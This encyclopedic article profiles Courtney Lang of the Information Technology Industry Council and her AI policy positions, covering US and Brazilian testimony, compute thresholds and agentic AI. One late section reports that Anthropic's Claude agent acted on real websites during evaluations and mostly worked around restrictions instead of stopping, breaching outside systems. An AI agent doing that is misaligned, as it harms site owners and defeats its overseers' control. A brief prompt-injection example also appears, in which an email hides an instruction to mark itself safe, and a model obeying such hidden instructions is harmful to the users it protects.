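# Courtney Lang: career and AI policy work at the Information Technology Industry Council

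## Career and responsibilities at ITI

Courtney Lang is a vice president at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that represents technology companies before governments. Her title covers policy on trust, data and technology. She leads ITI's policy work on artificial intelligence (AI) and, according to her biographies, its cybersecurity portfolio. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where she works on global AI policy.

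### What ITI is and what its policy staff do

ITI was founded in 1916 and has staff on four continents, according to its job advertisement *Executive Vice President, Policy* (2024). Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, told the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026 that ITI had 80 member companies, including chipmakers, leading frontier AI labs (the developers of the most capable models), cloud providers and firms that build applications on top (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026). Lang also listed makers of network equipment, cybersecurity companies and internet companies in her earlier testimony (*Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, 2023).

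Many of these companies depend on one another, and a rule that suits one may hurt another. Flynn gave the example of a regulation on AI models, which would change how cloud companies allocate computing capacity to customers and plan new data centres, and would in turn affect the market for chips. An association with members in all three industries has to find a position they can all accept.

According to ITI's *Senior Director of Policy, Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Risk Management* (2026), a job advertisement dated 28 July 2026, whoever takes the job will run a monthly committee of member companies and work with them towards "consensus policy priorities". The senior director will then promote these priorities to governments by answering official requests for comment, preparing testimony and white papers, meeting agencies in Washington and their counterparts abroad, speaking at conferences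 and building coalitions with other groups. A typical comment is the letter that ITI (2020) sent to the Commerce Department on its plan for securing 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. ITI also issues press statements, which are shorter and quicker. When a bipartisan bill on infrastructure permits came out in September 2026, Jason Oxman, ITI's president, called it "an encouraging step forward" in *Permitting Reform is Essential to Maintain America’s Technology Leadership* (2026).

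Lang's statements on behalf of ITI are good evidence of what a group of companies with differing interests could agree on, but weaker evidence of what she would have argued if speaking for herself.

### From the Commerce Department to ITI

Lang has a BA in political science from Duke University and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University. Before ITI she worked at the International Trade Administration, the part of the US Department of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad. According to the Atlantic Council, her job there was to learn the business priorities of US technology companies and find ways around the trade barriers they faced in foreign markets.

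Her biographies highlight three projects. She set up and led the Trade in the Digital Economy Working Group, which dealt with digital trade barriers in Brazil under the US-Brazil Commercial Dialogue. In the Asia-Pacific, she ran a long-term project that encouraged "risk-based" cybersecurity, which focuses effort on the greatest risks. She also helped develop and carry out a strategy to support US competitiveness in 5G. The RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event where she has spoken, also lists the Internet of Things (networked devices other than computers and phones) among her fields.

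Lang's subjects at ITI were similar to those at Commerce, where she worked on behalf of American technology firms facing foreign rules. Her work there included Brazil, 5G and risk-based regulation, all of which she dealt with again in her later work.

None of her biographies gives dates for her move to ITI, her degrees or her years in government. The earliest dated evidence of her at ITI is a blog post of 16 June 2021 on the reporting of cyber incidents, written after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. It is the oldest of five posts listed in an undated copy of her staff entry from ITI's *About* pages, four of which are on cybersecurity. Two posts from 2022 deal with a new US incident-reporting law and the coming national cybersecurity strategy. In June 2023 she wrote about the European Union's AI Act, and that November about its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital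 products.

The date of her promotion is also unclear. She gave her title as vice president in her testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 November 2023. The RSA Conference profile gives the same title and lists a talk from 24 April 2023, but the profile is undated and could have been written after the talk. No biography mentions an earlier title at ITI.

*ITI proposes national AI strategy* (Mitchell, 2025) is the last dated source for Lang's post. This news report quotes her as vice president of policy from an ITI release of 7 November 2025 about AI agents, systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with little human intervention. The only source for her post as of December 2026 is the Atlantic Council's biography, which says she holds it "currently". She may still be there, but the biography does not prove it because it is undated.

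### AI, cybersecurity and the word "data"

Lang sets ITI's global AI policy agenda and directs its AI Futures Initiative, a group of technical and policy experts from member companies. She told Congress in 2023 that the initiative's purpose is to address AI policy questions as they emerge. The technical experts matter because some of these questions, such as which company in a supply chain can test a model for a given fault, are partly about engineering.

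The OECD, in its profiles of AI experts, credits John Miller, ITI's senior vice president of policy and general counsel, rather than Lang, with conceiving the initiative and helping to launch it. ITI published its first AI policy principles in 2017, before the earliest dated record of Lang working there. According to the OECD, Miller led the work on those principles and on further papers from 2021 to 2023. The Atlantic Council says Lang "led efforts" to develop recommendations on AI investment, security, privacy, regulation, public trust and international cooperation. The two accounts are compatible if Miller directed the team and Lang ran its AI work, but neither names the person who drafted any particular paper.

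The fullest account of her cybersecurity work comes from SICW, Singapore International Cyber Week, which lists her as a moderator. It names five areas:

- the security of 5G and later networks
- certification and labelling, by which a product shows that it meets a security standard
- cybersecurity standards themselves
- supply chain security, which concerns weaknesses that enter through a supplier's parts or software
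- incident reporting, the duty to tell a government about an attack

In July 2026, ITI advertised for a senior director to handle cybersecurity and supply chain policy day to day and to serve as its "primary" expert on both. These duties overlap heavily with the portfolio in Lang's biographies. The new post is under the senior vice president for the team, and the advertisement does not mention Lang. She may have kept overall charge of the field or handed it over. There is no such doubt about her AI role, at least up to the November 2025 release.

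The word "data" comes from the name of Lang's team, Trust, Data and Technology, which Miller founded and has led since 2015. According to the OECD profile, the team deals with AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy and the liability of online platforms. It also covers how organisations protect and manage data, when governments may see it and how it moves between countries. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, describes Miller's responsibilities similarly. Lang's own biographies list only AI and cybersecurity from these areas. They mention privacy only where it concerns AI systems, and they don't give her general responsibility for data protection or data flows.

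Other matters close to AI fall outside the team's work. Flynn, who works on government affairs and economic security, spoke to the Senate in 2026 about export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. An executive vice president for policy oversees the separate teams. *Movers and Shakers* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, reported Sean Murphy's appointment to that post from June 2024.

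The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, matters to both halves of Lang's portfolio. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. In her 2023 testimony, Lang urged Congress to encourage use of the framework and listed the work that a presidential order had just assigned to NIST. The agency was to write a generative AI companion to the framework, guidance on secure software development for generative models, guidance on evaluating and auditing AI systems, and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. NIST is a natural partner for a trade association because it develops its guidance with companies and cannot fine them for ignoring it.

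### Testimony in Australia and Brazil

Lang has testified to the Australian Parliament on critical infrastructure security and to the Brazilian Senate on AI regulation, according to both SICW and the copy of ITI's staff entry. Neither source gives a date or committee for the Australian testimony or indicates what she argued.

Lang appeared at least twice before the people working on Brazil's AI bill, first the jurists drafting it and then the senators revising it. The Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), a transcript from Brazil's upper house, lists her on a panel about regulatory techniques and the risk-based approach at an international seminar on 10 June 2022, with Eike Gräf of the European Commission and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum. The seminar was held by a commission of jurists responsible for replacing three earlier AI bills with a single text. Their proposal became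 bill 2338 of 2023.

On 4 September 2024, Lang spoke by video to the Brazilian Senate's temporary committee on AI. She was the first of five invited speakers, who had ten minutes each. The minutes and transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record only a simultaneous interpreter's Portuguese version of her speech, so her argument is clearer than her exact wording. In one line she appears to say that some of the bill's rights "may" be technically exercisable, although her argument seems to require the opposite.

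She began with individual rights, which articles 5 and 6 of the bill granted to people affected by AI. She said human rights were fundamental to trust in the technology, but the articles implied that AI posed a serious risk to them at every stage of a system's life, whereas she thought the risk usually arises at the end, when somebody puts the system to use. She also objected that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour some of the rights, which would create a privacy problem. She proposed deleting both articles and adding suitable obligations to article 18, which already bound the developers of high-risk systems.

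This made the definition of "high-risk" more important, and Lang wanted it narrower. The bill already exempted systems that were not decisive for an outcome or for access to an essential service. Lang welcomed this and asked for a further exemption for systems whose decisions had no significant effect on safety, human rights or basic services. She pointed to article 6 of the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task. She argued that the bill's criteria for assessing risk, in article 15, were too ambiguous for a company to know whether its product fell under them. She suggested a six-month public consultation to refine the criteria if the committee wished to keep them.

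Finally, she asked the committee to focus the bill's rules for general-purpose AI on the most advanced models. The bill regulated general-purpose systems, a category that included many low-risk applications. She accepted that advanced models can pose risks of their own and that their providers can make them safer and more transparent. But she argued that providers cannot foresee every use and should be responsible only for what they can reasonably address during design and development.

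Senator Marcos Pontes, who had called the hearing and chaired it, was receptive to Lang's position. He opened by arguing for a lean law because a detailed one could be obsolete minutes after it came into force. The next speaker, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado, supported Lang's comparison with Europe, saying that on some points Brazil had imported the EU's obligations but left out its exceptions. That is a fair point about exemptions specifically, and drafting can fix the problem.

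The proposal to delete the rights is harder to defend. Affected people can invoke a right themselves, whereas enforcing a duty on developers falls mostly to a regulator, and Lang's plan would limit that duty to high-risk systems. At the 2022 seminar, Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, had already argued that economic benefits cannot outweigh fundamental rights, and that developers should therefore assess the danger to those rights before a product reaches the market. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum described a Hungarian case in which a company used software to judge callers' emotions from recordings and decide whom to call back first. The data protection authority imposed a fine of 650,000 euros, but the maker of the software faced no consequences. Lang is right that the harm in such a case occurs in use, but the Hungarian outcome suggests that a law focused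 mainly on use can miss the firm that built the product. Her limit on providers' duties would leave part of that gap open.

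## Her 2023 testimony to Congress on how to regulate AI

Lang had argued the same position in more detail ten months before the Brazilian hearing, in written testimony to the US House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology dated 14 November 2023. The testimony is the most complete statement of what she argues for ITI, and she wrote most of it as "we", meaning the association. The hearing was about AI in communications networks, so many of her examples concern telephone companies and cybersecurity.

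The testimony is now three years old. Lang's examples of foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which others can build into many products) were Llama 2 and GPT-4. She devoted a section to an executive order that President Biden had signed two weeks earlier and that President Trump has since revoked. Her main question, what Congress should require of AI companies, is still unsettled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models.

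### When a new law is needed

Lang asked legislators to start from a concrete risk, supported by evidence, and then check whether existing law covers it. She argued that Congress should legislate only where the law is missing or inadequate. Any new duties should depend on how risky a particular use of AI is, so that harmless uses are exempt. The agency that already supervises a sector should also oversee AI there, because it knows the sector's risks best. ITI calls this a risk-based approach.

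Lang cited the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 as an example of existing law. It lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, act against robocalls and automated texts. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Frank Pallone (2023), the committee's senior Democrat, told the same hearing that scammers were already using AI to mimic people's relatives and take their life savings.

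In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a faked version of Biden's voice, and the following month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law. In March, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, another technology trade group, drew the same lesson as Lang in *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024). He pointed out that federal law already banned robocalls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without prior consent, and that using AI to impersonate someone and defraud voters could be wire fraud. Lang's example held up well because the FCC could act without a new statute, but the 1991 law applies to whoever places the call, not to the company whose software cloned the voice.

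Lang also listed copyright law for disputes over training data, consumer protection law for deception, product liability for physical injuries and civil rights law for discrimination. The list shows that AI companies are already subject to existing laws, but it is weaker evidence that those laws work well in practice. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to bring a discrimination claim.

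The Trump administration has taken a similar approach to computer crime. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted "broad, horizontal rules of the road" as well as rules for particular industries (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2023). Broad rules matter most for foundation models, because no sector agency is responsible for the models themselves. The FCC can judge an AI tool that manages a phone network, but the underlying model may also serve hospitals and banks.

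### Which uses count as high-risk

Lang opposed classifying entire sectors as high-risk, as some policymakers wanted to do for all AI in "critical infrastructure", such as power and telephone networks. She thought this would burden many low-risk uses, and proposed applying the label only to AI components that perform safety functions. One of her own examples shows why the distinction is useful. In early demonstrations, AI that adjusts how a network encodes its signals made the use of radio spectrum about 10 percent more efficient. A sector-wide label would put that software in the same category as a system that shuts down a failing reactor, which would be hard to justify.

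European legislators drew a similar line in the EU AI Act in 2024, which lists AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities. So the distinction is workable in law, but its boundary can be unclear. Lang described "self-healing" networks, which predict faults and repair them automatically, and accepted that there could be widespread consequences if an AI system in a telephone network failed. An outage can cut off emergency calls even if nobody designed the failed component as a safety feature. Legislators following her approach would have to specify whether such a component counts as high-risk.

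Broadband maps are another difficult case. Lang told the hearing that a machine learning model could use past data to identify buildings that the maps probably mark correctly as having adequate broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* (2023). Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected that data from rural areas can be too sparse and poor for this. She urged restraint in using AI for "critical government functions", because the maps help to decide where federal grants go. A $42.5 billion broadband programme was about to rely on this kind of checking. Mapping is not a safety function, but an error could lose a rural district its funding, and the districts with the worst data are often the ones that need the money most. In her written testimony, Lang presented mapping only as a benefit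 of AI.

For high-risk uses of AI, Lang accepted that organisations should follow a baseline of good practice, much of it from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides the work into four functions: assigning responsibility for AI (govern), identifying a system's context and possible harms (map), assessing the risks (measure), and dealing with them in order of priority (manage). The aim is a system that is reliable, safe, secure, fair and explainable, and that protects privacy. NIST added a "playbook" of practical suggestions, which Lang thought especially useful for organisations new to the subject.

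The framework is voluntary, but ITI had asked the government to explore writing it into federal contracts, which would make it binding on companies that want to sell to the government. That is a real concession, although it would require fairly little of ITI's members, who had helped develop the framework. Lang wrote that it captured many practices companies were already following.

Lang cited NIST's view that the field needed more work on benchmarks for measuring risk and trustworthiness, and asked Congress to fund it. She was right to ask, but the gap is also a problem for her approach. If duties depend on the level of risk and nobody can measure risk reliably, companies and regulators will disagree about which duties apply.

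### Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Lang wanted legislation to assign duties according to each company's role. She defined a developer as the organisation that produces the foundation model, and a deployer as the one that decides what the model is for and puts the wider system into operation. The same organisation may do both.

She illustrated this with a cybersecurity company that builds another firm's foundation model into its product. The model's developer gives the company information about the model, which the company uses to decide whether the model is suitable, fine-tune it (train it further for the task) and assess the finished product. The table shows how responsibilities are divided between the two.

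| | Developer of the model | Cybersecurity company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | How it chose and used the training data, and how it tested the model; often not the final use | What the product is for and how the model fits into it; often has direct contact with customers |
| Documents | The model's capabilities, limits and known risks, and the steps taken to reduce them | The risks of this particular use |
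| Assesses | Risks in the model itself | Whether and how to use the model, then the risk or impact of the product |

The logic is sound, since it makes little sense to hold a company responsible for something it can neither see nor change. But some risks need work from both the developer and the deployer. Lang mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Suppose the cybersecurity product scans incoming emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to mark it as safe. The developer can train the model to resist such tricks, and the deployer can limit what the model can do without a human check. Neither can remove the risk alone, which fits Lang's description of risk management as a shared responsibility but makes it harder to say who is at fault after an attack.

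The division also depends on developers being open, because a deployer can assess its product properly only "when equipped with necessary information from developers", as Lang put it. She wrote that developers "should" provide this information but did not say whether the law should require it. A large bank can demand the information in a contract, but a small firm that buys access to a model on standard terms has much less bargaining power and would benefit most from a legal duty.

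A law that sets duties by the risk of the final use, as Lang proposed, also does little to cover a model that is still in the laboratory. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites, as Lau and colleagues reported. These agents did harm before any customer had used them. Lang's scheme would still make developers responsible for testing and for risks in the model, and a developer that runs its own agent could also count as a deployer.

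### Biden's executive order

Lang had a mixed but mostly favourable view of the order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. She approved of its request that each agency examine AI in its own field, and of its support for American leadership abroad. She also welcomed a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data, and backed a bipartisan bill to establish it. She liked another pilot, in which the defence and homeland security departments would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software.

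At the hearing, Lang took a position between those of the two parties. Matsui praised the order, while the committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, criticised it for not taking a "market-driven approach", according to the law firm Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023). Lang thought the order tried to balance innovation with accountability, but that the wider debate had neglected innovation. Some of her evidence for the economic stakes was thin. She cited an Accenture survey in which 84 percent of 1,500 executives called AI critical to their growth. The survey dates from 2019, and executives' hopes for AI are weak evidence of what any particular rule would cost.

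Her objections were to the order's compulsory parts. Biden had imposed these under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. Lang asked who in the Commerce Department would collect this information, what it was for and how the department would protect it.

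These questions were reasonable, because a government file on the security of every leading AI laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. They were also about procedure, and Lang did not reject compulsory reporting outright. Pallone gave the main reason for it when he said that Congress and regulators need to understand how companies develop, train and operate their models before they can reduce the harms. A regulator that depends on what companies choose to publish will struggle to gain that understanding.

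Commerce partly answered Lang in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule under which it would collect the reports itself. The rule was never finalized. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and formally notified Congress that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

His own order of June 2026 replaced the requirement with a voluntary framework. As described in the Federal Register, it lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The terms include confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection, much the same safeguards that Lang had found missing in 2023.

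### Training compute as a measure of risk

Lang also objected to the use of compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. She doubted that computing power was "necessarily an indicator of risk", and she asked Commerce to specify the risks the order was meant to address.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was more specific than this suggests. A "dual-use foundation model" had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception.

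Under an interim rule, until Commerce had worked out its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (basic calculations such as a multiplication), or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10<sup>26</sup> if trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about a fifth of that compute. Lang's criticism fits the interim rule, under which a model's compute alone triggered the duty to report, much better than the definition.

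Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute is easy to calculate, and a threshold based on it exempts most smaller developers. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with each model's safeguards chosen using other evidence.

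Several legislatures have adopted such a filter. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although the provider can contest this and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10<sup>26</sup>. California also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

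The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model in ways a training threshold does not count, by using better data or letting it compute for longer when it answers a question.

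Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued for the three years since Lang testified, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would now need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That is less than half the EU's threshold, so a fixed threshold would miss the model. Legislators could lower the threshold over time, but it would then cover many more developers.

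Under Trump's 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations, rather than a compute figure, according to the Federal Register. This is close to what Lang asked for, because the test directly measures a specific risk. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside it. Developers also cannot easily run a classified test themselves, whereas they can calculate their training compute with simple arithmetic.

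Lang was right that compute does not measure risk, and efficiency gains since 2023 have strengthened her point. But in her testimony she offered no other way to decide which developers must test their models. Capability tests alone can't decide this, because nobody knows the result until someone has run the test. Regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide who must test, provided they update it and can add models that fall below it.

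### Transparency, content labels and privacy

Lang saw transparency as a way to earn public trust. In its 2022 transparency principles, ITI advised policymakers to decide what a disclosure is for and who will read it, and to ask for more disclosure where the risk is greater. She noted that several ITI members already published "model cards", documents that describe how an AI model works and what its limitations are.

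She warned Congress against requiring any one technique for labelling AI-generated content, because the methods were still developing and a single image or recording might need several. Some ITI members belonged to C2PA, a consortium that writes technical standards for recording where content came from. She also wanted public education to help people recognise AI-generated material. Participants in the hearing called for disclosure of such content, according to Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023). Lang's objection doesn't rule this out, since a law can require a label and let companies choose the method. Education is a poor substitute for a label in some cases, such as a phone call in a relative's cloned voice, when the victim has only seconds to decide.

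Privacy was the only area where she called for a major new federal law. She wrote that there was "a clear regulatory gap" and considered privacy legislation a necessary complement to any law on AI. Akin reported that the committee's leaders, Rodgers and Pallone, and the subcommittee's chair, Bob Latta, also wanted a national privacy standard.

They did not all want the same one. Pallone favoured "data minimization", which limits companies to the personal data they need, and "algorithmic accountability". He and Rodgers had taken a bill with strong provisions on both through the committee in the previous Congress. Lang wanted developers to have access to large and diverse datasets, arguing that more data improves AI. That need not conflict with privacy when the data consists of weather records or government maps, but it does when the data is personal.

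ITI had also objected to mandatory algorithm evaluations and impact assessments in privacy legislation. Lang repeated its complaint that the requirements were premature and might cover all algorithms, including those in ordinary software unrelated to AI. She argued that bias depends on the training data and on where a system is used, so examining the algorithm alone could mislead, and that assessors first needed technical standards. In her cybersecurity example, she presented an impact assessment as a normal part of a deployer's work. She therefore disagreed with the bill's supporters mainly about timing and scope. She gave no date for when the standards should be ready.

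## ITI's positions on accountability, AI agents and federal law, 2024 to 2026

Lang told Congress in 2023 that it was too early to require companies to assess the impact of their algorithms. In 2024 ITI published a list of practices that it said AI companies were already using, with impact assessments first. The list was largely consistent with her testimony, because ITI offered it as guidance and still objected to making assessments mandatory.

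### The AI Accountability Framework

The list is the core of ITI's AI Accountability Framework, an 11-page document from 2024 on high-risk uses of AI and on frontier models. Cate Burgan, who covered the release for the trade publication MeriTalk, named Lang as the vice president who spoke for ITI. Lang called the framework "a guide that policymakers can build on". Its seven "baseline" practices are to:

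- assess risks and impacts early, and keep doing so throughout development
- test frontier models for vulnerabilities before release, and address them
- document an AI system and share the information with other companies in the supply chain
- tell people when they are using AI and give them a basic explanation of it
- train on data that is secure, accurate, relevant, complete and consistent
- design systems to be secure from the start
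- appoint AI risk officers and train staff who work with AI

Lang's testimony divided duties between developers and deployers. Her 2024 statement also mentions integrators, the companies that build a model into a larger system. Some of the practices belong to one company, since only the developer can test a frontier model before anyone else has it. Others depend on each company passing on what it knows.

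The standards body ANSI (2024) advertised a joint ITI and NIST event on AI accountability for 30 July 2024, with Lang, Miller and Oxman among the speakers.

A list of what companies already do can help newcomers catch up, but it requires nothing new of the leading companies. ITI used a concept it called "auditability" to address whether companies follow the listed practices.

### Keeping records and facing an audit

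Burgan describes auditability as an organisation keeping documentation of its risk assessments. For example, a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first would keep a record of the risks it found. If the system later harmed patients, an investigator could consult that record.

But the hospital would decide what went into the file, and nobody outside would have to read it. An independent auditor can repeat a test, question the staff and notice that a test is missing. Auditability makes such an audit possible without requiring one. It has some value, because an auditor can do little with a company that kept no records, but the public has to rely on the company's own account until someone outside checks it.

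ITI has not opposed audits in principle. When NIST asked for advice on carrying out Biden's executive order, ITI said that evaluation and auditing should match the risks of the technology, according to Potomac Officers Club's *ITI Responds to NIST's Call for Safe AI Development, Use Recommendations*. This leaves room for outside audits of the most dangerous systems. Illinois has since gone further than ITI's framework. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law of its kind.

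### "Understanding Agentic AI"

ITI published *Understanding Agentic AI* on 7 November 2025. Grace Dille of MeriTalk summarised its subject as AI that can plan and reason over several steps and act on its own within boundaries set by the user. For example, a chatbot can suggest flights, while an agent can also book them. Lang, again the spokesperson, said "We're still learning about the impacts of agentic AI" and called for dialogue between industry and government. Neither Dille nor the other reporters who quoted Lang named her as the paper's author.

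The paper identifies several risks of AI agents. Collins (2025), in *ITI Urges Policy Action to Address Agentic AI Risks, Strengthen Governance*, reported that one is "jagged intelligence", the tendency of highly capable models to fail unpredictably at basic tasks. In an automated process, one such failure can cause a series of others. Attackers can also manipulate agents through prompt injection, by corrupting their data ("data poisoning") or by gaining access to the tools the agents use. When an agent causes harm or departs from what people intended, it may be unclear who is accountable. People who trust agents too much may make poor decisions and lose skills they need.

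ITI mainly advised adapting existing guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to agents. It also wanted industry-led open standards and protocols that would let agents from different companies work together securely. Collins adds that ITI urged policymakers to "enforce" transparency between companies in the supply chain. The verb is stronger than Lang's wording in 2023, but it may be Collins's own.

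Much of the remaining advice was about getting agents into use. ITI asked governments to write national AI strategies, prepare workers and replace outdated computer systems so that agents could make better use of public data. Relying on existing guidance was reasonable in 2025, when there was little experience of agents to base a law on, but there was much more by the end of 2026.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

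The breaches that AI companies disclosed in 2026, some of which occurred on government websites, are an obvious test of ITI's advice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared with a video about a hacking incident at the AI developer Anthropic. The network called the incident "the fourth of its kind". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes such cases. Its model, Claude, had acted on real websites when Anthropic did not intend it to, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

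ITI's paper anticipated the general problem behind these incidents when it warned of agents that depart from human intent. But most of the security risks it describes involve an outsider who tricks or hijacks an agent, whereas in these incidents the agent was the intruder and no attacker had to manipulate it.

The NIST framework is the measure most likely to have helped. A developer that applied it thoroughly would ask what an agent could reach if it ignored its instructions, then cut off whatever the test did not need. Anthropic later took a similar step by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The precaution was available, but the framework is voluntary and lets each company decide when to take it.

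Open protocols would have been less effective. They could help a website recognise an agent and refuse it entry, but this works only if the agent complies. Replacing old government computers, which ITI wanted for other reasons, might have made some of the sites harder to break into.

The biggest gap concerns what happens after a breach, because the recommendations Dille and Collins list include no duty to report an incident to the victim or the government. Transparency between suppliers and customers does not help a website owner who is neither. State legislators had already written reporting duties into law, and ITI was asking Congress to override state rules on AI.

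### ITI's case for one federal standard

In October 2025, ITI responded to a White House call for ideas on reforming AI regulation. According to *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025), ITI complained of conflicting federal rules, outdated privacy and copyright law, and a growing number of state laws. It asked the administration to work with Congress on a single risk-based federal standard that would preempt, or override, state regulations.

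The submission also asked agencies to revisit the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under Biden, so that federal policy would be consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan. This request is in tension with ITI's preference for voluntary measures, because such commitments are a weak substitute for law if companies can ask to reopen them when the government changes.

Smith quotes Lang in support of the submission, but her statement was milder than the submission's central request. She said that US policy had to be "effective, clear, and flexible enough" for AI and did not mention the states. Oxman, ITI's president, was more direct. On 10 December, he urged Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses would not have to deal with fifty sets of rules, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption,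 US 'standard'* (2025).

ITI's chief evidence was that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, though a bill creates no compliance costs for companies until it becomes law. CCIA, another technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills that year, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is still many laws for a small company to track. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

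The Senate had already rejected a cruder version of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The day after Oxman's statement, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cutting off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for broad preemption, with no new regulator and no "open-ended liability" for AI companies, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026).

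In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with new federal duties. It included incident reporting, whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that ITI praised the draft. In welcoming a bill with compulsory safety duties for frontier developers, ITI had moved some way from its 2024 framework.

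### Flynn's testimony to the Senate

A week later, Flynn gave the Senate banking committee a different set of priorities, and his written testimony does not ask for preemption. That probably has more to do with the hearing, where much of his argument concerned trade and export controls, than with a change in ITI's position.

Flynn welcomed Trump's voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to advanced models. He asked Congress to give a statutory basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that assesses such models. He also wanted lawmakers to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. And he sought action against foreign rivals that "distil" American models, or train new models on their answers.

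On export controls, Flynn said Congress should give the responsible agency clear direction, staff and money instead of writing technical limits into law for years at a time. He backed a $215 million increase in the agency's budget. The same reasoning would support a frontier AI law that lets a regulator update the technical details, provided the regulator has the expertise.

### The defence of state law

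In the United States, state laws are the only binding safety rules written for frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the financial news site The Paypers (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and its audit requirement follows later.

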